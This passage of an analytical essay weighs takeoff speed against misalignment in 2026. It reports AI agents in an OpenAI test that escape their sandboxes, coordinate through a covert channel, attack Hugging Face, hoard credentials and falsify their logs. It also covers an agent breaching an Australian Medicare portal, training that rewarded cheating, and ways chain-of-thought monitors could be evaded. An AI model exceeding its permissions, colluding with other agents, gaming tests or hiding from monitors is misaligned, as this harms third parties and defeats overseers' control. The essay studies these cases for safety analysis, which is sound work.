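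Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some early progress was less impressive than it looked, and later doublings represent more progress.

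In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse when a task required judgement. METR staff found none of the new AI tests they asked the models to design useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

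Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark as a forecast, but a weaker reason to dismiss a fast takeoff, because AI might greatly speed up research by doing only the parts that are easy to check.

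Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. At that point the public evidence favoured the view that progress would be rapid but regular.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR used internal data, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Since October 2025, those scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is about two years of progress in one, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*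 explains.

Much of the measured acceleration comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Outsiders could see the acceleration only because Anthropic gave METR access. This is a milder form of the secrecy problem that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed in 2008.

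METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in Anthropic's computing power, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI's extra help, so AI alone hasn't quite doubled it. This fits Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, in which the company found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the card.

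The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress again.

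Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but without that evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement about the fact that matters most for takeoff.

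In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether the speedup sustains itself

A company can improve its AI twice as fast as before without starting an intelligence explosion. It might just have a better tool, as engineers did when they stopped drawing by hand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks whether there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

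In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself when

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra AI ability from better algorithms) > 1.

The first factor is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets this factor at 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch's index when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

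Nobody has measured that middle factor well, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. It would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

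Newer polls are less reassuring. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model were less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, that doubling would put the return above 15 per cent. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, since people answered them quickly, and a person who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues think the true return has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

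Crossing this threshold wouldn't necessarily cause a fast takeoff. Suppose the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes seven months and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take about three years and five months, so institutions would have years to respond even though the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The acceleration might also stay *narrow*, with AI getting better at tasks such as coding and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. METR's finding about judgement suggests this is a real possibility. A narrow system could still discover a method of learning that helps with everything else, as the paper notes. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident.

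### The attack on Hugging Face

The evidence about misalignment is easier to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran many copies as separate agents, in environments isolated from the internet and from one another. Hundreds of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage.

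OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they set up for themselves. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the attack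 gained them nothing.

This is close to Russell's coffee robot. Gaining access to other computers looked useful for the agents' tasks, so they didn't need a drive to dominate to try it. Some also began to collect access and passwords that might help the group, even when these didn't help with their own tasks. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for such incidents, but several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions and then joined it. One hesitated until another agent told it to go ahead, and it treated that message as permission. Others refused to take part, so they had kept at least some of what training had taught them about right and wrong.

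OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded them. Byrnes warned in 2025 that rewards for success could encourage cheating. The same kind of training produced much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics, so one method has helped both to speed up AI research and to teach AI to cheat. This is modest evidence that faster progress and misalignment share a cause, though it concerns today's speedup and not a fast takeoff.

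People had chances to stop the attack. Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with a security problem in early July didn't know how important this was. They repaired the affected system, which also cleared the agents' messages, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. An alert led it to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

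OpenAI already had better safeguards on its products. In later tests, the model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when run with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. Shlegeris had predicted in 2022 that companies would focus on problems that hurt their products.

### Eighty-four days

An earlier breach shows how long correction can take. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicine during an internal test. After failing to get the data it wanted from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this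 could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports a total delay of 84 days before OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, including the 30 days after the company discovered it on 11 August. OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its warning to an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents from the Australian parliament, says that staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

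The formula for growth during a delay, 2^(delay / doubling time), gives an idea of how much this mattered. Using METR's four-month doubling as a rough stand-in for growth in ability, the 30 days between discovery and notification give

2^(30/120) ≈ 1.2.

Counting from the breach itself gives

2^(84/120) ≈ 1.6.

By the end of the delay, AI was perhaps one and a half times as capable as at the start, so a remedy for the old problem would probably still be relevant. If ability had doubled every 10 days, it would have doubled about eight times, making AI about 340 times as capable. This calculation crudely treats a longer time horizon as greater ability in general, but it shows why a slow bureaucracy could keep up with the progress of 2026 and might not keep up with a fast takeoff.

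The 54 days before anyone at OpenAI noticed were more serious, because even a small, survivable failure can't serve as a warning until someone sees it. The agent broke into the Medicare portal about three weeks before other agents attacked Hugging Face. If someone had noticed the break-in at once, it might have led OpenAI to change its tests.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing for two weeks some of the training of models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its more capable models during training and testing. When the most severe alerts go off, staff should now stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. If the alarm works, that is much shorter than the earlier 54 days.

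In late September OpenAI paused again after another agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer.

AI may also help fix faults. In a study that Anthropic reported in August, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. If such work succeeds outside a study, it will shorten the time between noticing a fault and fixing it, but it will help less with faults that nobody has thought to target.

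OpenAI says these pauses delayed its most advanced research. They support the idea that misalignment can slow AI down by making its developers cautious, but the effect was brief and uneven. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked the whole industry to slow down while, according to METR, his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

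### How the predictions did

Some of what happened in 2026 fit LeCun's account fairly well. No AI suddenly advanced beyond human control. Engineers found serious faults while they could still switch the systems off, and OpenAI withheld a model that it couldn't trust. The first agents that broke their instructions did not set off a catastrophe.

LeCun's comparison with jet engines fits the incident less well. An engine that explodes during testing damages its test stand, but the agents OpenAI was testing damaged another company, and deciding not to release their model would have come too late to prevent that. "You just don't build it" doesn't help much either when people discover that a system is unsafe by building and testing it. Testing AI agents safely is itself a difficult part of the problem.

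The year's events were also evidence against the view that misalignment would matter only in a fast takeoff. Agents pursued goals their makers hadn't intended, recognised that they were breaking the rules, and did harm while AI was still improving over months and years. This supports Carlsmith's decision to leave speed out of his argument. It doesn't show that slow progress is as dangerous as fast progress, since people had time to investigate the attack and change their methods before much more capable agents arrived.

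The brake on self-improvement that Salib described had little visible effect in 2026. If METR is right about what caused the acceleration, Claude has been helping Anthropic build Claude's successors. Salib could fairly reply that nothing in 2026 established that Claude meets his conditions, such as having long-term goals.

Yudkowsky's prediction about the first critical try is still untested, because none of these systems could have taken over. The agents' behavior gives some support to Shlegeris's hope that AI will become willing to misbehave well before it is able to win. But breaking into a server to pass a test is very different from wanting to overthrow humanity, and the time between AI wanting to do that and being able to could still be short.

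### Why surviving these failures doesn't settle the matter

Suppose 100 incidents like these occur and none is catastrophic. If they are independent and all have the same chance of catastrophe, that chance is probably below 3 per cent, because at 3 per cent there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 100 was catastrophic. From this we can learn something useful about agents of the same kind, but very little about a more capable agent, whose chance of causing a catastrophe may be quite different.

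The Hugging Face agents failed partly because they lacked skill. They misunderstood the scoring, got in one another's way and wrote down much of their reasoning in words that investigators could follow. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Developers are working hard to make agents more capable, so a later group with similar goals might coordinate better and leave a much less informative record.

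OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. The monitoring also relies on reading the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss misbehavior if a future model reasons in a way people can't follow or learns to leave out incriminating thoughts.

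LeCun could reply that engineers will improve their monitors too, and that the attack gave them the kind of information they need to do it. That reply is good if the improvements change what the agents try to do. OpenAI now rewards its models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and researchers could check whether more capable models still do this when they think nobody is watching. If they do, the fix has carried over to more capable models, as LeCun's argument requires.

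One of the investigators was more worried. Their personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic if AI keeps improving at the pace of 2026, since agents will probably make more visible mistakes. But even a sharp fall in incidents would be hard to interpret, because engineers might have repaired the agents' goals or the agents might have become better at avoiding detection.

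## What the link does to estimates of risk

Nobody knows how likely a fast takeoff or a misaligned AI is, so this example uses invented figures to show what a link between them would do. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 20 per cent and misalignment a probability of 30 per cent. A misaligned AI causes a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time if takeoff is fast, but only 10 per cent of the time if takeoff is slow, because people then usually correct the AI. The example ignores catastrophes that don't need a misaligned AI, such as a tyrant with an obedient army.

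If the two dangers are independent, they occur together with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. Misalignment with a slow takeoff has the other 24 per cent, so the total risk is

0.8 × 6% + 0.1 × 24% = 7.2%.

Suppose fast takeoff and misalignment share a cause, as Byrnes argues, and misalignment has a 60 per cent probability if takeoff is fast. Both then occur 12 per cent of the time, and the total risk rises to 11.4 per cent. If misaligned AI instead tends to hold back its own improvement, misalignment might have only a 10 per cent probability given a fast takeoff, and the total risk would fall to 4.4 per cent.

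| | Independent | Tend to occur together | Each makes the other less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M given F) | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Total risk | 7.2% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Total risk if catastrophe needs both | 4.8% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Total risk after learning that takeoff is slow | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Total risk after learning that takeoff is fast | 24% | 48% | 8% |

P(F) and P(M) start at the same values in every column, and only the link differs. A link alone is therefore no reason to expect a low risk. If the dangers tend to occur together, the link raises the risk, especially if catastrophe requires both.

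Someone might instead mean by it that both fears rest on the same mistaken picture of AI, so both are unlikely. That could be a good argument, but it works by lowering P(F) and P(M), and the link then makes the two together more likely than those lower figures suggest. In the earlier made-up example about brain-like AI, someone 95 per cent sure that language models would come first put fast takeoff at about 14 per cent and misalignment at 23 per cent. Multiplying those gives about 3 per cent for both together. But if the two are independent once we know which kind of AI arrives, the correct figure is about 5 per cent, because most of the chance of getting both comes from the unlikely case in which she is wrong about the kind of AI. Ignoring the common cause misleads believers much less than sceptics, since someone 95 per cent sure of brain-like AI would get 59 per cent instead of 61.

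The link matters only to the extent that speed makes a misaligned AI more dangerous. In this example

total risk = 0.1 × P(M) + 0.7 × P(F and M),

where 0.7 is the difference between the 80 per cent and the 10 per cent. If a misaligned AI caused a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time even in a slow takeoff, the three totals would be 14.4, 16.8 and 12.8 per cent, which are much closer together. If people couldn't make any use of extra time, the totals would be identical.

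Learning that takeoff will be slow lowers the risk in every column, but the size of the drop depends on the link. If fast takeoff and misalignment share a cause, a slow takeoff is also evidence that the AI's goals are better. The probability of misalignment falls from 30 to 22.5 per cent, and the risk falls by four fifths. If each makes the other less likely, the probability of misalignment rises to 35 per cent, and the risk falls by only a fifth. If catastrophe requires both, a slow takeoff reduces the risk to zero whatever the link. So for someone as confident of a slow takeoff as LeCun, the risk depends almost entirely on whether the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe after a slow takeoff is 10 per cent, as assumed here, or closer to zero or 40.

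### Six steps and about 5 per cent

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated how likely each of the six steps in his argument was to be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps were true.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
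| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the six steps, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He doesn't put much weight on these numbers. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for each step, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. The estimate also depends a good deal on when it is made. Someone who is now sure of the first two steps but keeps his other figures gets 9.9 per cent.

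Carlsmith leaves speed off the list but counts it as one influence on whether people can correct power-seeking AI. He also separates several ideas that people often treat as one. For example, progress can be fast without breaking from past trends, or without putting one developer far ahead. His 40 per cent estimate for the fifth step already allows for speed, since he says that a trillion dollars of damage needn't lead to humans losing all power, especially in a slower takeoff.

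Carlsmith gives no separate figures for fast and slow takeoff, but invented ones can show the effect. Suppose takeoff has a 20 per cent chance of being fast, and the fifth step has a probability of 70 per cent if it is fast and 32.5 per cent if it is slow. The weighted average is still 40 per cent. If speed affects none of the other steps, learning that takeoff will be slow lowers the total risk from 5.1 to 4.2 per cent, and learning that it will be fast raises it to 9 per cent. So if LeCun is right about speed, Carlsmith's estimate falls by less than a fifth on these figures. It would fall further if a slow takeoff also gave engineers time to make safe systems easier to build, which would lower the probability of the third step.

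Carlsmith's doubts about correction come partly from history. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have. But emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the problem by the 1980s. People can fail to act on decades of warning if stopping is expensive and many actors have to stop.

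### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates built from many steps often go wrong in the same way, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages while still picturing a weak candidate. But if Trump survived the first four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to survive the fifth.

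A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the AI industry is either careless or careful, with equal probability, and a disaster requires it to train a dangerous system, release it, and then fail to stop it. A careless industry makes each mistake with a probability of 90 per cent, and a careful one with a probability of 10 per cent. Seen separately, each mistake has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5 per cent. The true figure is

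0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if we update each one on the steps before it. The probability that the industry trains a dangerous system is 50 per cent. If it does, it is probably careless, so the probability that it releases the system is 82 per cent. If it releases the system, the probability that it fails to stop it is 89 per cent. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again 36.5 per cent. This is the rule for P(F and M) with one more step, and it is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another.

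Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that businesses get decent forecasts by estimating how many customers will make it through each stage of a sale. But he agreed that people find it hard to imagine a surprising event and change their minds as much as they would if it happened.

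Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He says that when people try to sound reasonably unsure about every step, they push each probability towards a half. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6 per cent and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. He suspects that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent has more to do with this habit than with AI. His own estimate was 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent when he quickly filled in all six, and he took the gap as a sign that he makes the same mistake.

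The evidence that Carlsmith makes this mistake is mixed. His report also includes a three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. If using more steps lowered the estimate, the three-step version should have given a higher one. But he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then, so he may have chosen the shorter version's figures to match. In any case, the eight-point gap between Soares's two totals is small beside the gap between 5 and 77 per cent, so most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about AI rather than the number of steps.

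Soares doubts that many AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, partly because he expects AI to improve so rapidly that it skips that range. The fifth step would then follow almost automatically from the fourth. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been thinking about raising his figure for the fifth step. Raising it from 40 to 80 per cent would double his total to about 10 per cent. Beliefs about takeoff therefore affect how strongly the later steps depend on the earlier ones, even in an argument that never mentions takeoff.

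Carlsmith answers more generally that some claims do require many things to be true. It is not a fallacy to multiply the chances of winning the lottery, being struck by lightning and being eaten by a shark on the same day. If a hidden factor connects the steps, he says, a good argument makes that factor its own step. In the model above, that would mean first asking whether the industry is careless. This also seems the best way to treat a possible common cause of fast takeoff and misalignment, because it is easier to judge whether AI will stop relying on imitation, and what would follow, than to guess how strongly two vaguely defined dangers are correlated.

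Soares also objects to how the items in the list are chosen. One could equally say that humanity survives only if it has 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent. With his illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival would be 22.5 per cent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many ways something could happen makes it look too likely. Ten independent routes to catastrophe at 5 per cent each give a total of 40 per cent, but if the true figure for each is 1 per cent, the total is under 10 per cent.

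### What a fast catastrophe would need

Two papers from November 2026 try to be more exact about speed. Both are unreviewed preprints, although anonymous reviewers commented on an earlier version of one of them. That one is by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu. He divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions:

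- T1: A superintelligent AI exists.
- T2: It either already has the knowledge it needs or has to acquire it.
- T3: If it has to acquire the knowledge, it does so quickly.
- T4: It quickly turns the knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
- T5: With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause one.
- T6: It quickly misuses that ability.

"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks. If all the conditions hold, a fast catastrophe follows. An AI that already has the knowledge can skip T3. Speed is part of T3, T4 and T6, and Luuk puts the alignment problem in T6. He assumes that T6 holds and asks whether the other conditions could be met fast enough.

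This leaves out an important dependence between the AI's goals and how it gains control. Luuk gives no probabilities, but suppose that T1 and T5 hold, that the AI has a 40 per cent chance of having or quickly getting the knowledge, that it then has a 30 per cent chance of quickly gaining control, and that a superintelligent AI has a 30 per cent chance of having bad enough goals (T6). Multiplying these gives 3.6 per cent. But if an AI has seized control of, say, a weapons system, that is evidence about its goals. Unless people handed it that control, the probability of T6 may be more like 80 per cent, which raises the total to 9.6 per cent.

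Luuk's main argument is against T3. However clever an AI is, he says, it can't learn how the physical world works without experiments, and experiments take time. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked centuries of mathematics and measurements. Luuk tests the idea in a simulation where agents look for useful hypotheses among useless ones. An agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise chooses at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

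β + (1 − β) × r.

When r is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the cleverer agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Across the simulated scenarios, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly took about 95 times as long. Making agents wait for permission at certain points cut the cleverer agent's advantage in a digital setting from 8.6 to 2.8 times.

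These results follow largely from how Luuk sets up the simulation. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests. It can't help the agent design an experiment that settles fifty questions at once, or discover something by reasoning from old data. The limit of nine times also isn't very reassuring, because it depends on the choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent. With a much weaker ordinary agent, the simulated advantage reached 82 times.

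The argument is still a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent new weapons over a weekend if doing so required months of laboratory work. As Luuk accepts, it is much weaker for anything an AI can test on a computer, which includes much of AI research. He recommends keeping physical steps in dangerous processes, such as keys that two people have to turn. But he concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence could quickly find and use, such controls are futile and alignment is the only protection left. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way out of their test environment even though they were far from superintelligent.

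### When delay lowers the risk, and when it raises it

The other November paper is by an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, c, rises from 0 to 1 over this period according to

dc/dt = φ(c) × √(xK).

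K is a laboratory's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on making AI more capable. The factor φ(c) grows tenfold during takeoff, because better AI speeds up research. The danger per month, which Gan calls the *hazard*, is

λ = [h(c) + k(c) × dc/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h(c) is the danger of having AI of ability c in use for a month. The term with k(c) is the danger of training a stronger AI that nobody yet understands. S is safety knowledge, which grows with time and reduces both dangers. H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

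Gan takes the danger to be misalignment and assumes that more capable AI is more likely to have unintended goals and better able to escape control. The link between speed and misalignment is therefore an assumption of the model, which can be used to work out the link's consequences but not to test whether it is real. Most of the main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. Gan presents this as a scenario, not an estimate, and repeats the main calculations with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

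Slowing down has two opposite effects. People know more about safety when they reach each level of ability, but they also spend longer living with dangerous AI on the way there. In the model, each month of safety research removes about 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. At full speed H is 1.386, which gives the 75 per cent. Suppose the laboratories stop for a year at the start of takeoff and then continue as before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, puts the hazard of the wait itself at 0.018. A year of learning leaves 35.6 per cent of the later hazard, so the new total is

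0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511,

and the probability of catastrophe falls to 40 per cent. This isn't a discovery, because Gan chose the rate of learning to produce that result, which matches the AI Futures Project's guess about what strict safety rules would achieve. But it shows what the benefit depends on. If people learned nothing during the year, the wait would add about 0.028 and remove nothing, and the risk would *rise* slightly, to about 76 per cent.

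The timing of a pause matters as much as learning. At full speed the hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end, which would mean a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. With Gan's figures, a one-month pause at the start adds about 0.002 to the total hazard and removes about 0.11. The same pause nine tenths of the way through adds about 0.36, because the AI in use is already very dangerous, and removes only about 0.03, because little of the takeoff remains. In this model, the total hazard is therefore lower if the slowdown comes early and the last stage passes quickly.

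That advice about the last stage is hard to trust because the model assumes the danger ends when takeoff does. This might be true if AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. But if a superintelligence with bad goals would be just as dangerous a year later, hurrying to build one wouldn't avoid the danger. The model also assumes that the dangerous AI stays in use during the pause. If people could switch it off, waiting would be much less dangerous.

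Christiano worried that progress would be faster after a pause, and this happens in Gan's model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another companion paper, points out that a laboratory that pauses reaches each later stage with more computing power.

Gan mainly asks why laboratories would go so fast if slowing down is safer. In his scenario, one more month of delay at full speed lowers H by about 0.083. Each of three competing laboratories has too little reason to accept that month, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and might lose the market to a rival. A common rule that set their pace to maximise their joint payoff would make takeoff last 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to 6 per cent. If the delay could be at most 12 months, the best common rule would leave the risk at 47 per cent. If only one laboratory slowed to the pace of the 69-month rule, the others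 would slow down a little, and the risk would be 57 per cent. This is a problem for "you just don't build it", because a careful company that stops alone removes only part of the danger.

In Gan's model, a slow takeoff therefore depends on people's choices as well as on how technology develops. If the pace depends on competition, the time LeCun counts on to make repairs could shrink just when each company has most to gain from hurrying.

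The model does support one of LeCun's own proposals. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. They would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan adds that, in practice, open releases come late and are incomplete, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out misuse, so it can't be used to judge whether a slower race would justify giving the same findings to someone like Nielsen's doomsday cultist.
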